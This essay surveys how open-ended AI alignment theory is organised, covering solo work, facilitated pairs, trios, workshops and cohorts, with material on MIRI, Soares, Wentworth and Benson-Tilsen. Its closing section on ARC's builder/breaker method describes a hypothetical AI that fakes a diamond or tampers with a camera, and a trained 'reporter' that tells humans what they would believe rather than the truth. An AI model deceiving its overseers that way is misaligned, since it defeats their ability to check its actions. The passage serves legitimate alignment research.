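# Working Alone, in Pairs or in Groups on Open-Ended AI Alignment Theory

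## What open-ended alignment theory is and how people work on it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they train models, probe them and measure how they behave. A much smaller number do conceptual and mathematical work. Open-ended alignment theory is the part of that work that deals with questions nobody has yet managed to state properly, so stating the problem is a large part of the job. Its best-known branch, agent foundations, studies formally what agents, goals, beliefs and reasoning are.

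People who work on open-ended alignment theory disagree about how to organise it. Some think a theorist should work alone on one line of thought for years. Others talk their ideas through with a partner, go away with a group for a week, or join a programme in which mentors supervise newcomers. The disagreement matters because a capable person can spend months on this work without knowing what to do next.

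### An example: trusting a successor

If an AI system can design a better version of itself, it should have good reason to think the new version is safe before handing over control. What would count as a good reason?

In a simple formal model, an agent reasons from a set of mathematical axioms, T, strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It designs a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor will meet too many situations for the agent to check each action in advance, so the agent needs a general argument. The argument is that the successor acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever the successor does is safe.

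The trouble is in the middle step. If □φ means "T proves φ", then to rely on its successor's proofs, the agent must prove □φ → φ in T for every safety claim φ that might come up. But Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The agent can therefore trust a proof of φ only if it could have proved φ itself, which defeats the purpose of having a cleverer successor. And if T did prove □φ → φ for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including the false ones. The agent can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Alignment theorists call this the Löbian obstacle. The tiling agents problem is their name for the wider project of designing agents that can approve successors that reason as they do.

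Löb's theorem is precise, but how to respond to it is an open question. Some theorists looked for other logics in which the argument works. Others gave up on proof, arguing that real reasoners mostly use probabilities. Each response changes the question. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations until 2024 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, now offers a later version to fellows at MATS, a ten-week research fellowship in the same city: "When should one boundedly rational learning-theoretic process come to trust another?" This version drops proof and adds learning and limited computing power. It is not obvious that answering it would also answer the original question.

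Work on tiling agents also continued after a solution to the original tiling problem was found. In a long account of MIRI's research published under his name, Nate Soares, then its head, mentioned that he had "stumbled across" a solution and said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually" (MIRI, 2018). Arb Research, a research consultancy, still listed tiling agents as a live line of work in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*.

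### Why the work is hard to organise

Open-ended alignment theorists do not broadly agree on what the problems are, so they lack the shared basis that lets a laboratory divide its labour. The Arb Research review lists nine theory agendas that have little in common. One is to develop a theory of how concepts form and translate between minds, and another is to prove what a training process would guarantee given enough resources. Soares of MIRI wrote in 2018 that naming a problem precisely is half the battle, and that he and his colleagues were confused about how to name theirs.

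MIRI uses the term "deconfusion" for turning a vague or contradictory intuition into a question precise enough to work on. Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old, or a good mathematician in 1700, could ask what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞, but would not find a satisfactory answer. Georg Cantor's work made it possible to ask instead whether the members of two infinite sets can be paired one to one, and to get an answer.

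Until that happens, a theorist may lack traction. Having traction means having a next step whose result would be informative. Someone stuck on the successor problem has traction if she can ask whether the obstacle remains when the agent needs only 99 per cent confidence in its successor, because either answer would change what she tries next.

Experiments seldom help settle disputes in open-ended alignment theory. Any competent logician can check a proof, but no comparable check shows whether a theorem's definitions capture what we meant by "trust". Logical induction, for example, is a MIRI result that describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Soares did not much care about the particular algorithm. He was excited that somebody could now write down a theory of the matter, when a few years earlier nobody could. He also complained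 that AI research has no venue for announcing "I used to be confused about X, and now I can say Y", partly because Y usually sounds obvious once stated. If he is right, outsiders will struggle to tell a real advance from a platitude.

It also takes a long time to learn whether a research direction works, and the clearest case comes from MIRI's own history. In 2017 MIRI began a new research push that relied more on engineering, parts of which grew from ideas its researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun working on about two years earlier. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the group expected this research to die soon. In December 2020 he wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Outsiders know of no decisive test in between, though MIRI had kept most of its results private by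 default since 2018. The leaders' loss of hope may well have been sound judgement, but it was not the same as a failed prediction, and nobody else had the material to check it.

Because researchers get so little outside feedback, their work depends heavily on their own abilities. One of the two that come up constantly is tacit skill, which a person can use and show but cannot fully put into written instructions. Michael Faraday, for example, understood electromagnetism through an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell found the mathematics for it.

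Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are known. A mathematician who can prove almost anything but can't tell which theorems would bear on alignment has skill without taste. The description of Demski's MATS stream includes roughly this warning for applicants. MIRI used to hire only people whose taste was extremely close to its own. It relaxed this rule a little in 2018, when its leaders thought the new work had begun to provide its own guidance on what to pursue.

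### Four arrangements

A lone researcher pursues one research direction, meaning a single theorist's approach to the problem and the intuitions that guide it, and consults others as needed. Pairs and trios think together regularly. Sometimes one member acts as facilitator, drawing out another's idea without adding to it or steering it. Workshops and retreats bring a group together for a short, intense period, and MIRI ran them for years. A mentored cohort is a group of newer researchers whom a programme admits together for a fixed term. MATS is the main example.

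Few people always work alone or always work with others. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, hosts MATS fellows in its offices and expects a typical fellow to spend about a quarter of the time collaborating or learning about other people's research. That leaves most of the week for working alone, though still as part of a cohort. In practice, people usually have to decide how much to work with others, and at what stage of an idea.

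### Who does the work in 2026

For most of the 2010s, MIRI was the obvious example of an organization working on open-ended alignment theory. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013. In 2018 MIRI said it was working directly on the core research problems and leaving outreach to others.

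MIRI has since more or less reversed its priorities. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in an early 2024 strategy update that MIRI ranked policy and communications above research and that its objective was an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, saying she thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage beyond the short term.

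In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about such research producing significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. In the comments, a staff member explained that the leaders together did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought the research's existence was net-positive.

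I doubt that the end of this team is evidence against institutes or against teams.

MIRI's stated reason was a shortage of time, and by then Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability. That view applies equally to people working alone and in groups.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (abramdemski, 2024) reported in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI's decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. Commenters under the newsletter discussed how much the theorists should work together. One, who was helping the team find a new home, wrote that it had not yet settled on a leader or an agenda, and that an umbrella organisation for individual researchers was the likely short-term answer. Another replied that the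 team should not aim for a shared agenda, and that if one emerged it should come out of people's separate explorations.

In reply to a post by Roko about MIRI's activities in 2024, a member of its communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from the end of June, covers a daily AI news commentary, an op-ed for a global halt and six papers by the institute's technical governance team. It mentions Soares as a public speaker and debater, and lists no theory research.

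The remaining work is more scattered. Demski has a stream at MATS, whose current programme runs from September 28 to December 4. ARC works on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, and also recruits through MATS. Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, an effort to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. About three people work on it full time, funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute also has its own theorists.

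John Wentworth, an independent researcher, often works with David Lorell on natural abstractions, the theory of how concepts form and translate between minds. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly a researcher at MIRI, has written essays on agency and on how to think about confusing subjects. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, is relevant here mainly because it ran Refine, an early incubator for people with unusual conceptual approaches to alignment.

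People who work on alignment theory also meet in person. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in Pittsburgh in March. Iliad's *Announcing* advertised a broader gathering on mathematical alignment, planned for more than a hundred people in Berkeley in August.

### The limits of the evidence

All the arguments about how to arrange this work rest on thin evidence, partly because the groups are so small. Alex Altair, who leads an agent foundations group called Dovetail, said in a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that the group averaged two full-time researchers over 2024. In groups that small, one unusually able person or one unlucky year can make an arrangement look very good or very bad.

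Most of the testimony comes from people who chose the arrangement they describe. MIRI's claim that its researchers could think more freely in closed retreats rested on the researchers' own reports, and the institute was defending a policy of secrecy at the time. The researchers may have been right. But people who do well alone tend to work alone and then recommend it, and those who tried it and gave up rarely write about it. Programmes also have a selection problem, since they pick members for promise and cannot easily tell how the same people would have done without them.

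The worst problem is that the field has no agreed measure of success. Counting publications undervalues a researcher who spends three years finding the right question. The Arb Research review lists 65 outputs across its nine theory agendas, compared with 44 for sparse coding alone, a single technique for analysing the insides of neural networks. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and admitted that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". A commenter also found invented titles in one section, though not a theory section. Asking theorists' peers to judge the work would avoid undervaluing slow research, but peers have their own research tastes, and disagreement about taste is much of what divides the field.

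## The case for leaving each theorist to an individual direction

Nate Soares of MIRI made the best-known version of this case in 2023. In his terms, highly skilled researchers "stack" if several of them can speed up one research direction, so that a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He thought that alignment researchers did not stack, and that anyone who arrived with the skill and drive to do more than incremental work started a new direction.

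Soares saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes. In his view, adding Wentworth did not really speed up either of them, and adding Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's Refine incubator, did not speed up any of the other three. Kosoy, he thought, overlapped with none of the four. He allowed that a leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem in nearly the same way, as Kosoy seemed to have done with Alex Appel. He guessed that a leader with partners like that, and with other people handling operations, might go about twice as fast, but he offered no measurements to support this.

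His explanation is that the space of possible approaches is enormous, people differ widely in their intuitions, and most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them. So a new person who has one will probably take a new direction. On the problem of trusting a successor, for example, one theorist may feel strongly that the answer lies in a better logic, and another that trust is a kind of forecast one learner makes about another. If the second theorist works on the first one's logic, she can check the proofs, but she has little sense of which lemma to try next.

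Soares called this pattern "fine and healthy", and thought that fields often grow this way, as individuals go off in their own directions and later generations follow whoever found something good. He also called it a reason to worry, because it means recruiting more theorists may not bring a solution much closer.

### What Soares tried

Soares said that he had tried a few ways of getting several people, each capable of leading research, to lead it in the same direction, and that he had failed. He did not say who they were or how long he tried. In *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me*, he described a related effort to reach agreement with people whose views were far from MIRI's. He estimated, very roughly, that he had spent about 100 hours with Christiano, though it might have been 50 or 200, and another 105 or so with four people at the funder Open Philanthropy.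 He tried plain argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none of them noticeably helped. In 2014 he had half hoped that people shut in a room together would eventually agree, but he concluded that weeks together would not be enough.

He advised pursuing whatever line you think is fruitful, as long as it doesn't harm everyone else, without first settling your disagreements with the rest of the field. He still recommended writing up your views, because this refines them and may attract people who share them. He also saw some use in occasionally clashing with someone who thinks very differently, because it exposes weak arguments.

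This is decent evidence that senior people rarely convert each other, but weaker evidence about stacking. Most of the people on Soares's list were assessing research for a funder, and the hours were spent trying to agree rather than dividing up a project. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means can still use each other's calculations. Alignment theorists have less of that common ground, because they often disagree about which calculations are worth doing.

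A closer test came when one leader, Soares, made a serious attempt to follow the direction of another, Wentworth, and wrote up his conclusions in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*. He thought Wentworth had some fine intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but was unimpressed by the technical ideas about natural abstractions. Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations, but doubted that this fully explained why they saw the work differently. This is the result to expect if Soares's explanation is right, but it is only one case, and Soares had already formed his explanation when he reported it.

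Several commenters thought that Soares had given up on coordination too easily. One pointed out that a good AI researcher need not be a good project manager. Coordinating able people is a separate skill at which even the best-paid managers in the world often fail, so a few failed attempts by an amateur should not be surprising. The commenter recommended giving the job to specialists. This seems right, and Soares himself said that others might succeed where he had not. But a manager can only divide up a problem that someone has stated, and better meetings will not help two theorists who can't see why each other's next steps matter.

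Another commenter blamed incentives. Academic journals reject papers that don't build on earlier work. LessWrong, the online forum where much of this argument took place, has no such rule, and its readers reward people for inventing their own formalism. The commenter thought the field's understanding of agency would be several years further along if people had built on the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who has a mathematical theory of how organisms predict their surroundings. Nobody can check that estimate, but the objection offers another explanation of the same facts. Able newcomers may start new directions partly because doing so is more fun and earns more credit.

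### How much time would more theorists save?

Soares illustrated his worry with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every theorist's direction would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Adding more theorists would save no time, because the solution would still arrive 30 years after the first theorist started.

Real paths differ in length, as Soares went on to say, so extra people do save some time on average. A simple case shows how much. (The numbers are illustrative and are not Soares's.) Let each path take between 20 and 60 years, with every length in that range equally likely, and let n theorists set out on independent paths on the same day. Once the first 20 years have passed, the chance that a given path is still unfinished y years later is 1 − y/40. The chance that all n are unfinished is (1 − y/40)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 40 gives 40/(n + 1), so the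 expected wait for the first success is

20 + 40/(n + 1) years.

One theorist takes 40 years on average, four working separately take 28, and a hundred take 20.4. If the single theorist gets enough help to work twice as fast, in line with Soares's guess, her expected time falls to 20 years, which is shorter than for any number of unaided theorists working separately.

On these numbers, a second able person would do best to help the first, which makes it harder to use the argument to keep theorists on separate paths. Soares would presumably reply that most able people can't help, because they lack the leader's intuitions, and that the few who can are hard to find. So the case for individual directions depends much more on his claim about intuitions than on his toy model.

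The result also depends on the 20-year minimum. One commenter suggested an exponential distribution instead, in which a project is equally likely to succeed in any given year, however long it has been running. If each project takes 30 years on average, the first of n succeeds after an average of 30/n years. For four theorists that is seven and a half years, the same as with perfect stacking. A theorist is probably less likely to finish in her first year than in her twentieth, so some minimum seems reasonable, but nobody knows how long it should be.

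Soares had argued in an earlier piece, *A note about differential technological development*, that some alignment research has to be done serially over many years. He imagined that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, 900 of which can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that can't be sped up, so even an unlimited staff would need 25 years. If human-level AI were 26 years away, work that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if that work also completed all 900 of the parallel person-years.

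He thought theory belonged mostly in the slow part. He doubted anyone could produce something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher would "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years" and rework the basic concepts. A commenter noted that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers split up their work far more easily, as wartime projects show. Another replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knew how to do it even in principle, and that many people could work in parallel once somebody found a framework. *How to parallelize "inherently" serial theory work* asked for ways to speed up the slow part, while admitting that the request might seem impossible.

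### Dead ends and borrowed insights

In the toy model every path succeeds. One commenter thought it closer to the truth that most research directions lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which without trying them. If each direction has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, one theorist has a 10 per cent chance of success. With four theorists on different directions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. Doubling the speed of a theorist whose direction won't work may only help her find that out sooner. This seems to me the best argument for individual directions. It doesn't require Soares's claim that able people can't help each other, only that nobody yet knows which of them to help.

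The case for individual directions may also hold only for a time. Several people in the discussion thought it sensible for theorists to spread out until some direction produced something good, and then for many of them to move to it. In one account of MIRI's thinking, hundreds of people would try hundreds of angles, and much of the field would then switch to whichever had produced good results. But the field has no agreed measure of success, so it would need some other way to recognise those results.

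The toy model also leaves out insights that pass from one path to another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that doubling a factory's inputs can at least double its output, whereas a second research team may only rediscover what the first one found. More researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the work, do it at the same time and usefully recombine the results. Individual directions make the work easy to divide and do at the same time, but they make the results hard to recombine.

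One commenter mostly accepted this, and thought one leader's result would rarely be useful to another, but argued that every direction, including the failures, helps map the problem for later researchers. The first people to worry about AI had to look into dozens of plausible ideas. Someone who arrives later can read what happened to those ideas and choose a more direct path. Soares similarly remarked in passing that the workable paths may be visible only to people who learned the field from the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts. If so, when a theorist starts matters less than what they have read, and solitary work loses much of its value if nobody writes it up.

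### Deference, and problems that are hard to explain

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion because he worries about how other people influence a theorist's beliefs. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he tells newcomers to assume that they are already deferring on many important questions, meaning that they have adopted other people's views without examining them. He thinks this is normal and necessary but will probably stop them from contributing much. Deferring is most dangerous with background assumptions, because these determine what a person investigates. People can go for years without questioning one, and by then they have built a research career on it.

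He gives himself as an example in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). Around 2016 he was working on decision theory and could explain at some length how it would help with alignment. He now wishes he had first said that he was working on it because Yudkowsky was, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics. He thinks many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and that together they put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI.

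An earlier essay, *Dangers of deference* (2022), describes the mechanism. Someone who copies an opinion doesn't get the reasons behind it, so she can't tell which new evidence should change her mind. The problem is worse in groups. If four people believe something because a fifth does, a listener who hears all five may count one piece of evidence five times. The group's members also share the same errors, so they leave many possibilities unexplored.

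This affects the calculation about dead ends, which assumed that the theorists' chances were independent. Theorists with separate agendas may be exploring much less than they appear to be if they share an assumption. Suppose four theorists have all borrowed one assumption from the same senior figure, and it has a 20 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each direction has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, they all fail. Each theorist still has a 10 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 per cent rather than 34. Adding more theorists who share the assumption can never raise that chance above 20 per cent.

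Benson-Tilsen's other two reasons concern the choice of problem. He thinks the most important problems in alignment tend to be illegible, meaning hard to explain and hard for others to recognise as important. Such problems attract less funding, fewer jobs and fewer collaborators, so a theorist who insists on collaborators will tend to drift towards problems that are easier to describe. She may not notice the drift, because wanting collaborators affects what she believes. He advises researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because it would bring them colleagues, recognition or money, and to look immediately for the deepest reason it might fail.

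These warnings about borrowed beliefs and tempting problems are plausible, but working alone does not protect against borrowed beliefs, since a person can also defer to a book. A blunt colleague might point that out. Benson-Tilsen does not recommend isolation either. He wants people to study what others have learned while doubting their background conclusions, and he has mentored several people himself. He also doesn't think anyone can stop deferring altogether. His main remedy is to say openly when you are deferring, so that others can argue with the person you got the view from.

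Under *Dangers of deference*, one of his readers objected that relying on other people's beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes you right more often, so long as you rely on mainstream thinkers. Another proposed that explorers should defer to others about what is worth looking into, then use their own judgement about what is true. That seems a good rule for someone starting out, since it lets them use a senior theorist's research taste without adopting that theorist's conclusions.

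Wei Dai, who proposed an influential approach to decision theory, asked why people had deferred to Yudkowsky at all. He thought some of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had been obvious at the time, and anyone about to spend a career on the subject could have become an expert on its main questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take a career, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them as a beginner.

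### The company that solitary pioneers kept

Soares's historical cases are open to dispute. One commenter had the impression that collaborating with mathematicians had made both Einstein and Grothendieck much more effective. Another noted that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200, but didn't know how many were about physics. Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for a geometry for curved space, and according to one reader, Grossmann found the right one within a day.

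Grossmann certainly saved Einstein time, but as a helper on Einstein's direction, which Soares's argument allows for, and Einstein still needed about three more years to reach his final equations. The example counts more against the mountain lair than against the claim about stacking. Soares's own example of Napoleon is odder. Soares was struck by the thought that Napoleon could have won easily if he had been everywhere at once, since Napoleon never found other generals with his spark. That suggests that several Napoleons would have stacked very well. Napoleon lacked anyone who thought as he did, which is Soares's point about intuitions again.

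A few famous cases, such as Einstein's, can't settle the matter. A survey of many discoveries would be a better test. When LessWrong featured Soares's argument, the person who selected it asked for historians to list important discoveries, find out how each was made and see whether the distinction between serial and parallel work held up.

Other commenters doubted that theorists on LessWrong work alone in any meaningful sense. One wrote that the forum lets people share ideas long before they have a publishable paper, and that this turns early, confused thinking into a group effort. He said he could have come up with the same criticisms himself, but it would have taken him longer. This is a fair objection to the idea that theorists work in isolation, but it leaves Soares's position mostly intact, because he told people to write up their views and to expect small shifts from talking to opponents.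 He advised against waiting for agreement before choosing a direction.

Public discussion can also go badly. In the exchange about Yudkowsky, Wei Dai thought Benson-Tilsen was defending deference, and Benson-Tilsen insisted repeatedly that he was attacking it. Wei Dai eventually acknowledged a misunderstanding, though he thought the essay had invited it. Benson-Tilsen barred Wei Dai from commenting on his posts, and later withdrew the harsh reason he had given. Both have long experience in the same small field, yet much of their effort went into establishing what Benson-Tilsen had meant.

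### Where Soares and Benson-Tilsen stand now

Neither man now regards alignment theory as the best hope. Soares wrote in *Hashing out long-standing disagreements* that he had come to expect less from his own direct research, and by 2024, as MIRI reported, he wanted people to enhance human cognition first. This fits the stacking argument, which he had always presented as a reason to think alignment needs many years of sequential work. If adding people cannot shorten that work, the remaining option is to find more time. Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the hard problem, thinks stopping research towards human-level AI is more important than alignment theory, and he too considers amplifying human intelligence a better use of effort.

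He still advises people who want to try. In comments under his 2025 advice to researchers, he said he had suggested the same plan to perhaps ten people: take some job, spend five hours a week on alignment research entirely from scratch, write about it, and do more if it goes well. He didn't know whether it had worked for anyone, except possibly a few who ended up at MIRI, himself included. He guessed that most people adopt their employer's opinions and lose the slack or the motivation to keep investigating. He thought the obvious way to find out whether a newcomer can contribute would be to pay for one to four years of independent inquiry, which he admitted is expensive for everyone involved.

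## The case for pairs and trios

A theorist can work with a partner and still pursue her own line of thought. The best-known argument for working this way is in Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022), which describes how he trained newcomers at MATS that summer. He credits its central claim to Soares, who later argued that alignment theorists do not stack. The claim is that the hard step in theory is making a vague concept or story precise enough to turn an intuitive argument into a proof, and that at most two people can do this together, with the second only facilitating.

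The wording is Wentworth's, and he had not asked Soares whether he endorsed it. It does fit Soares's argument about stacking, because a facilitator doesn't need her own intuition and only has to help the theorist express his.

### What a facilitator does

A facilitator can help a theorist just by listening. Programmers sometimes explain a bug to a rubber duck on their desk, because explaining it often shows them the mistake. A skilled facilitator also asks for examples, sums up what she has understood so far, restates the core of the argument and lets the theorist correct her.

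Wentworth thinks all of this comes down to keeping her mental picture matched to the theorist's. He took the idea partly from Eli Tyre, who had noticed that helping people find the question their disagreement depends on takes the same ability as distillation, which means writing up somebody's research so that others can follow it.

A facilitator is not supposed to steer the conversation, propose solutions, point out how the idea might fail or add her own ideas. Wentworth's reason is that vague ideas are fragile, so a listener can easily destroy one by accident and replace it with another.

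Suppose a theorist working on the successor problem has a hunch that an agent should trust a successor whose mistakes it could recognise afterwards, but he can't yet say what "recognise" means. A helpful colleague remarks that this sounds like calibration, the property that events forecast at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration, unlike the hunch, has a definition, a literature and some theorems, and by the evening the two of them are working on calibrated successors. That may be a good problem, but it isn't the original one, because a well-calibrated successor could still make mistakes that the agent would never notice.

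The theorist could hardly have defended his idea, because he had nothing on paper to compare with the replacement. If he had heard the same remark a week later, with a rough definition written down, he could have seen at once that calibration was a different idea. The ban on suggestions therefore makes most sense early on, and much less once the idea has a definite form.

Nobody can keep to the ban completely, because restating an idea means choosing words for it, and those words bring assumptions. Even a request for an example favours the parts of an idea that have simple examples. The theorist has some protection because he decides whether the restatement is right. Most people intervene too little anyway. Wentworth found that "approximately 100%" of people in the role were not annoying enough, meaning that they let vague answers pass when they should have interrupted to ask for something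 more concrete.

### From a party to a conjecture

Wentworth made this into an exercise for two people. One starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a mathematical conjecture, while the other facilitates. He suggested five loose steps, using a party as an example, but doubted they were close to the best ones.

The theorist begins with a concrete story. A host wants ten people in one room on one night. If each of them had, say, a hundred ways to spend the evening (Wentworth left the number open), there would be 100¹⁰ combinations, and the host wants just one. Whenever the theorist says something abstract, the facilitator asks what it corresponds to physically.

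In the story, many of the host's actions have to "point in the same direction" to get everyone into the room. The invitations must all give the same time and place, and if half of them differ, the plan fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each guest has a 1 per cent chance of turning up without a correct invitation and a 90 per cent chance with one. With ten correct invitations, the chance that everybody comes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If five of the ten give the wrong date, the chance falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.01⁵, or about six in a hundred billion.

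The theorist then states the claim in general terms, saying that for a system to steer part of the world into a small part of its possible states, its actions must consistently point in the same direction. The facilitator has him repeat this slowly, several times. She names each important thing in the sentence and asks what kind of mathematical object it is. An action could be a choice from a list, and the small part of the possible states could be a set or a probability distribution. "Direction" is harder to define because invitations have no literal direction.

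The fourth step is to find formal properties for these objects. In Wentworth's example, P′(X) is a probability distribution over states of the world in which the party succeeds. Many of the host's actions must lead to outcomes in the top n per cent, as ranked by

E[log P′(X)].

The logarithm is high for states that are typical of a successful party and low for the rest, and an action's score is the average over the states it might lead to. Two actions point in the same direction if both score well against the same P′. (P′ has to give every state at least a little probability. Otherwise any action that left some chance of failure would score minus infinity.)

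Last, the pair check the degrees of freedom. Wentworth compares this to school geometry, where you can imagine a diagram wiggling to see which parts can move. The theorist asks what could vary in the story, and whether the same things can vary in the mathematics. If they can't, or if the mathematics allows other things to vary, the formal statement has left something out or put too much in.

For instance, Wentworth's host has a single night in mind, but suppose he would be equally happy with Friday or Saturday. P′ then covers both nights. Scored individually, an invitation for Friday does as well as one for Saturday, so five of each could all rank in the top n per cent. The formal condition would hold, but the party would still fail. The theorist now knows that either P′ must settle on one night or each action's score must account for the other actions. The facilitator can reveal this problem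 just by asking whether the party could be on another night. Wentworth insists that she ask such questions and not answer them. If anything is still vague, they go back to the story and start again.

The theorist ends with a conjecture he hasn't proved, but its formal condition is precise enough that a single counterexample could show it is wrong. The phrase it replaced, "point in the same direction", was too vague to refute.

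There is little evidence that the exercise works. Wentworth wrote that people reported getting a lot from doing his workshops once, but that remark covers about a dozen exercises, and he had no idea whether any of them produced a lasting skill. The party is also an easy example, since he made it up to illustrate the steps, whereas a theorist with a confused hunch about trust might repeat them for weeks.

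### Wentworth's teams of three

Wentworth put his 2022 participants into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". He got the last term from Tyre, and it combines "distiller" and "facilitator". The distillitator helps the theorist in conversation and writes up the team's work for everyone else.

The experimentalist provides information that theorists need and can't get by thinking alone. The number of possible theories is huge, and only a tiny fraction are true or useful. Picking one theory out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, or the answers to about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Experiments can supply a lot of information, but only to someone who knows which ones to run. Thirty factors that can each be on or off give more than a billion combinations, and the experimentalist needs theory to decide which to ignore.

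Wentworth's model for this was Jason Crawford's history of the transistor. Researchers noticed odd behaviour in semiconductors, thought of a theory to explain it and built a device based on the theory. The device didn't work quite as expected, so they had new odd behaviour to explain. Since few people are good at both halves of this loop, Wentworth thought it made sense to pair specialists. He wanted people with skills in theory, experiment and writing, but found it hard to recruit people with even two of the three.

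He also noted that theorists are the hardest of the three to recognise, especially as most aspiring theorists are bad at explaining things. An experimentalist can point to machine learning experience and a distillitator can send in writing, but a promising theorist may have nothing to show except a confusing conversation. If that is right, a good facilitator might be useful before the research starts, by helping to find out whether there is an idea behind the confusion.

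Wentworth put the limit at three people actively working on the same thing in the same place at the same time. Larger groups must split the work into separate pieces, or somebody will be watching passively at any given moment. He thought teams of four could work but usually did no better than teams of three, and that teams of five usually did worse because they break into subgroups. He based these rules of thumb on experience and gave no measurements. Counting pairs also favors small teams if everyone has to understand everyone else, since three people make three pairs and five people make ten.

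Only two people can work together on turning an intuition into mathematics, but a research project involves enough other work to occupy a third. While the theorist and the distillitator work on a definition, the experimentalist can listen or write code. Wentworth also wanted the roles to be flexible. Each person had to make sure their own part happened when nobody else was doing it, but otherwise he wanted everyone to do a bit of everything so that they would understand each other's work.

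An experimentalist is only worth adding as the third member if there is something to test. Wentworth studies how concepts form, so an experimentalist can look for them in trained networks. She would have much less to do on the Löbian obstacle. She could train two small learners and see when one comes to rely on the other, but measuring them would not show whether proof is the right standard for trusting a successor. For theory of that kind, Wentworth's trio is more or less reduced to a pair.

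*MATS Models* argues for trios and describes how the teams were designed, but it reports no research that came out of them, so it doesn't show how well they worked. Wentworth thought the programme was too short. It lasted three months, including three weeks of training, and he estimated that he would need closer to a year to produce researchers with a range of skills like his own.

### A partner who attacks

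ARC, Paul Christiano's nonprofit, developed a method that gives the second person nearly the opposite job. A "builder" proposes a solution and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the method by applying it to a problem. At the time, ARC recommended the report as the clearest way to understand how it did research.

In the problem, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera would show under each plan it considers, and it chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly for such a plan, the system must in some sense have worked out that the video would be misleading. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions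 about what it has worked out, and the problem is how to make sure the reporter answers honestly.

The builder first suggests training the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently, hoping that it will also answer harder ones honestly. The breaker proposes a test case in which the system and the humans each reason with a different network of linked variables. The builder describes the reporter he hopes for, which translates the system's variables into the human ones. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. People are always right on the training questions, so the two reporters give identical answers and training does not favour the honest one.

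The builder may then argue that the breaker's case is implausible and ask for more details to find a contradiction. If this succeeds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

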